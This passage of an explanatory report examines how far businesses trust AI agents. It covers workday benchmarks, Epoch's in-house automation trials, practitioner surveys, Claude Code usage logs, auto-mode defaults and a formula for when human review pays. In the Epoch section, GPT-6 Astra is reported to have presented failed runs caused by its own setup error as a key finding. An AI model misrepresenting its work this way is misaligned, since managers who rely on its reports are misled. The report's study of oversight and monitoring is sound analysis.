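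The best models now do much better on office work. ORGWorld tests whether agents can complete a simulated nine-hour workday, following the organisation's rules as their responsibilities change. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Two companies could therefore run the same project with different models and reach opposite conclusions about agents.

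Simulated workplaces leave out some of what makes real ones difficult. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which introduces another simulated-workplace test, points out that TheAgentCompany creates or resets the environment for each task. Unlike a real company, the simulated firm has no history of operations, and its employees do not each see different information.

The research group Epoch AI avoided this problem by testing models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, and would consider a task safe to automate at a score of 100%. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

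Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI could do 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have left a manager who trusted the write-up worse off than one who had received nothing.

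In November, Epoch published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A company that chose its agent by such a ranking would still need someone to check the agent's work.

Epoch's work calls for more judgement than a £40 refund does, so these results probably understate what agents can do in routine jobs. For example, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. It handed over the task once the AI was good enough, as we would expect from the incentive argument. This also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a lack of reliability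 was what had held people back.

### Why companies cannot check agents well enough

A company needs to know that its agent is reliable before deploying it, and it cannot learn this from a score on somebody else's test. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about their use of AI in software development. In seven companies, the most advanced AI in regular use was an assistant that helped with jobs such as writing and explaining code. Four had agents with narrow tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one had several agents working together. Four of the 12 had also built or tested more advanced systems that they had not put into regular use.

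The researchers trace this gap to two problems. The first is that agents lack information that employees have. One participant said that "the agents do not have all the information". Product knowledge is scattered across documents, old code and separate departments, and models are seldom trained on a company's private programming languages or internal rules. Confidentiality makes this worse, because some companies will not send their data to an outside provider and have to run smaller, weaker models on their own machines.

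The second problem is that companies cannot automatically verify that an agent's work is right. Tests can show that a program runs, but they cannot fully show that it does what its designers intended. One company that works under safety regulations built a set of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. It kept the system experimental because its engineers could not document the required limits on the behavior of a system that may give different answers to the same question. The practitioners surveyed for *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, also named reliability as their main difficulty.

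People therefore still check the agents' work, and the checking grows with the agents' output. Two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking and debugging the AI's. This is Branwen's bottleneck, but a faster model would not remove it, because the company has nothing to replace the reviewer with. Agents are already useful where people can check the output easily. One company's code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours.

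The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, because the researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, and relied on what participants told them. But software development should be one of the easier places to deploy agents, because compilers and tests catch many errors automatically. Much other work has weaker checks. The online shop's software cannot confirm that the kettle arrived broken, although it can check that the refund does not exceed the kettle's price.

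## How much autonomy businesses give their agents

In mid-2025, far more companies were trying agents than were considering leaving them unsupervised. That May and June, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three-quarters were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as goal-driven AI tools that do not require human oversight.

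### What managers say they allow

Gartner attributes the gap to a lack of trust in vendors and to companies' doubts about their own readiness. Only 19% of the managers had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Most (74%) believed that agents gave attackers a new way into the organisation, and only 13% strongly agreed that they had the right structures in place to govern agents. Most still expected agents to be useful, with 53% predicting a significant effect on productivity and 26% a transformative one. A more accurate model would ease the worry about hallucinations, but companies would still have to secure and govern their agents.

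Gartner's definition is strict. If the online shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to £50 and an employee audits the log every Friday, a person still oversees the agent, so the shop would count in the 75% but not the 15%. We can't tell from the survey how many companies had this kind of arrangement, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to prevail.

Lichtenberg (2025) reports that only 6% of companies in a July 2025 survey fully trusted agents to run their core processes autonomously. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and computing services, sponsored the survey.

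Managers surveyed in late 2026 reported more autonomy. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* covers a survey by the accounting firm EY and Oxford Economics, in which 41% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders said agents could make or approve material business decisions. These figures can't be compared directly with Gartner's 15%, because an agent can act on its own or approve a large purchase while a person monitors it.

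Only 6% of the leaders in the EY survey said their organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. That fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that monitoring and limits will replace approvals. Having all three abilities is a demanding standard, and many of the other organisations may have some of them, but some seem to have given agents authority before building the means to supervise them.

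Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, reports that respondents with technical skills were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals by the programmers' website Stack Overflow. The survey found that agent use at work had risen sharply in a year, but that most organisations still limited what agents could do alone.

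Business leaders expect to loosen these limits. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most agents in use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. But 75% agreed that people working with agents create more value than agents working alone.

### How builders limit the agents they run

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results are based on the interviews and the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or in pilots. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10, and 47% said fewer than five.

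Short runs make sense when small errors accumulate, but limiting an agent's steps doesn't necessarily limit the consequences. The shop's agent might need only four steps to refund the kettle, so it could lose the money even with a ten-step limit.

The limits described in the interviews do more to contain the damage. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers always checks the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. It has freedom within each task but can't change the order or the goal. Another agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore without a fixed plan, and that team confined the agent to an isolated test environment. Most of these systems are close to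 Drexler's bounded services.

Human checking was also common. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% had people check whether outputs were correct and 52% used another language model as a judge, with many using both methods. Some teams had a model rate its confidence in each output, sent the low-confidence ones to experts, and had people check a random sample of the rest.

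Even with these limits, 83% of builders who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work preferred the agent. This figure probably overstates general demand, because teams that preferred the alternative would have been less likely to deploy an agent and appear in the sample.

The builders also needed speed less than Branwen assumes. About two-thirds could wait minutes or longer for a response, and interviewees said that agents this slow were still ten times faster than people. A delay for human review matters little when the work can run overnight. Reviewers' time still costs money, though, and 72% of respondents said they used agents partly to reduce the hours of human work.

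Pan and colleagues recruited many of their respondents through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Some companies' policies kept their teams from taking part. The researchers therefore present the results as evidence of how leading builders work, and caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. All the data predate the models of 2026.

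### What usage logs show

Usage logs record what people do with agents, which may differ from company policy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude, the company's AI model. Some come from Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and others from the service businesses use to build Claude into their own products. Anthropic earns more when customers use these products more, so it has an interest in showing that people trust agents with longer jobs.

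Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by timing each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled. Almost all shorter turns stayed about the same length throughout, so the increase came from a small number of ambitious jobs.

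The longest turns grew steadily longer, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That is plausible, but time is a poor measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work unsupervised in half the time and so appear less autonomous.

Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. Part of the difference may have other causes, since people who distrust the agent may stop using it before reaching 750 sessions, and experienced users may attempt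 harder jobs.

In products that businesses built on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls, the actions an agent takes with software. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because checking every step of a long job is impractical. Anthropic had Claude classify these actions, and Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower. But a business may also review the work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

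Nearly half of the tool calls were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programming tasks involve many small actions, which inflates their share of tool calls, but coding agents also stood out in McKinsey's survey. There is therefore much better evidence on how much autonomy programmers give their agents than on how much accountants or shopkeepers do.

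Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This resembles Drexler's division between strategic and tactical decisions. Each instruction from a user with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts may find it easier to delegate because they can give precise instructions and recognise a bad result.

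### Fewer approval prompts, more caution about live systems

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve the agent's actions one at a time. This seems to contradict a survey that month by the technology publication VentureBeat, which found that companies had become less willing to let agents change live systems without human review.

Claude Code used to ask permission before most actions that could change something, such as editing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions were probably safe, but Anthropic suspected that many people were approving prompts without reading them, the rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor warned of. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they did scrutinise the agent when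 the question was worth their time.

A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop prompting them about commands. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Users could still choose to approve actions themselves.

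Large businesses at first had to opt in to auto mode. On 28 September, Anthropic made it the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code (Anthropic, 2026). A company's administrators can turn it off, and organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start with manual approval. Anthropic also advises against relying on auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations.

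A vendor's default is weak evidence of what customers want, because many people never change their settings. But some businesses chose auto mode deliberately. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were leading its engineers to skip the checks altogether.

VentureBeat asked about a more consequential decision, whether to let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. In July, 75% of respondents whose companies used autonomous agents said their companies already allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year. By August, that share had fallen to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

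The samples were small. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at companies with autonomous agents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives the July sample as 108 enterprises. Even if the samples were random, each percentage would have a margin of error of about nine points. A fall of 19 points is too large for sampling error alone to explain, but VentureBeat drew each sample from readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each time.

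Machine Learning Times' *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in an earlier round of the survey, about two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them, although that figure may include companies without agents. The share may therefore have risen before it fell, and swings this large within a few months could reflect differences in who answered as much as changes in policy. The 56% also includes companies that only plan to allow unreviewed changes. Only 32% already let agents make them, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

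Respondents had reason to be cautious. Among those whose companies tested their AI before deployment, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer within the past year.

The two developments are compatible because they concern different decisions. A Claude Code prompt might be about running a command on a programmer's computer, while VentureBeat asked about changes to systems that customers use. A company can stop approving the commands and still review the finished work before releasing it. At Adobe, for example, the agents that maintain the website's pricing and promotional pages run in auto mode, and engineers receive the completed changes for review.

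### When human review is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps explain why a company might drop one kind of review and keep another. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake with probability *p*, that a reviewer catches a share *d* of those mistakes, and that each uncaught mistake costs *L*. Without review, the company expects to lose *pL* on each task. With review, it pays the reviewer's cost *c* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from the mistakes that get through. Review is therefore worth dropping when:

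*c* > *p* × *d* × *L*

If an agent makes errors on 2% of tasks and a reviewer catches half of them, each review saves an average of 1% of *L*, the loss from an error. At $2 per review, the company breaks even when *L* is $200. It should drop review if an error costs $100, because each review would save only $1, and keep it if an error costs $10,000, because each review would save $100. The break-even point changes with the agent's error rate, the share of errors the reviewer catches and the cost of review.

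| Chance of error | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Loss per error at which a $2 review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | $200 |
| 2% | 10% | $1,000 |
| 0.2% | 50% | $2,000 |
| 0.02% | 50% | $20,000 |

The table supports part of Branwen's argument. As agents improve, review costs more than it saves on a growing number of tasks, even if reviewers work as well as ever. Inattention has the same effect, because a reviewer who approves everything costs as much as a careful one and catches far fewer mistakes.

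The calculation also shows why a spending cap can make sense. An employee's one-minute check costs the online shop 25p. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, the employee catches half of those errors, and the shop loses the full amount of each uncaught one, checking is worthwhile for refunds above £25. The employee should check the £40 kettle refund. If the agent's error rate fell to 1%, the shop could raise the cap to £50 and let the kettle refund through. The formula counts only the shop's own losses. Refusals mostly hurt the customer, so a shop that follows the formula will check them too little.

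Programming differs from much other work in nearly every term of the formula. A mistake on a programmer's own computer usually does little harm, because the programmer can undo it before anyone else sees the code. Automated tests leave fewer errors for a human reviewer to find. One instruction can lead to ten actions, and approving each one takes more effort than reviewing a single plan. Mistakes do more harm and are harder to reverse once the code reaches customers, which would explain why companies that drop approval prompts still involve a person in releasing code.

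Most other agents get no fast, automatic feedback, according to Pan and colleagues. The one that prepares insurance approvals gets feedback only when an insurer refuses to pay or a patient's treatment is delayed. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine and finance may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust.

Companies also have to know the error rate before they can use the formula. To drop a $2 review of tasks where a mistake costs $20,000, a company needs an agent that fails no more than once in 5,000 tasks. The company would have to check about 15,000 tasks and find no errors to be 95% confident of that. A software company can run that many automated tests in an afternoon, but a firm that makes a few hundred such decisions a year would need decades.
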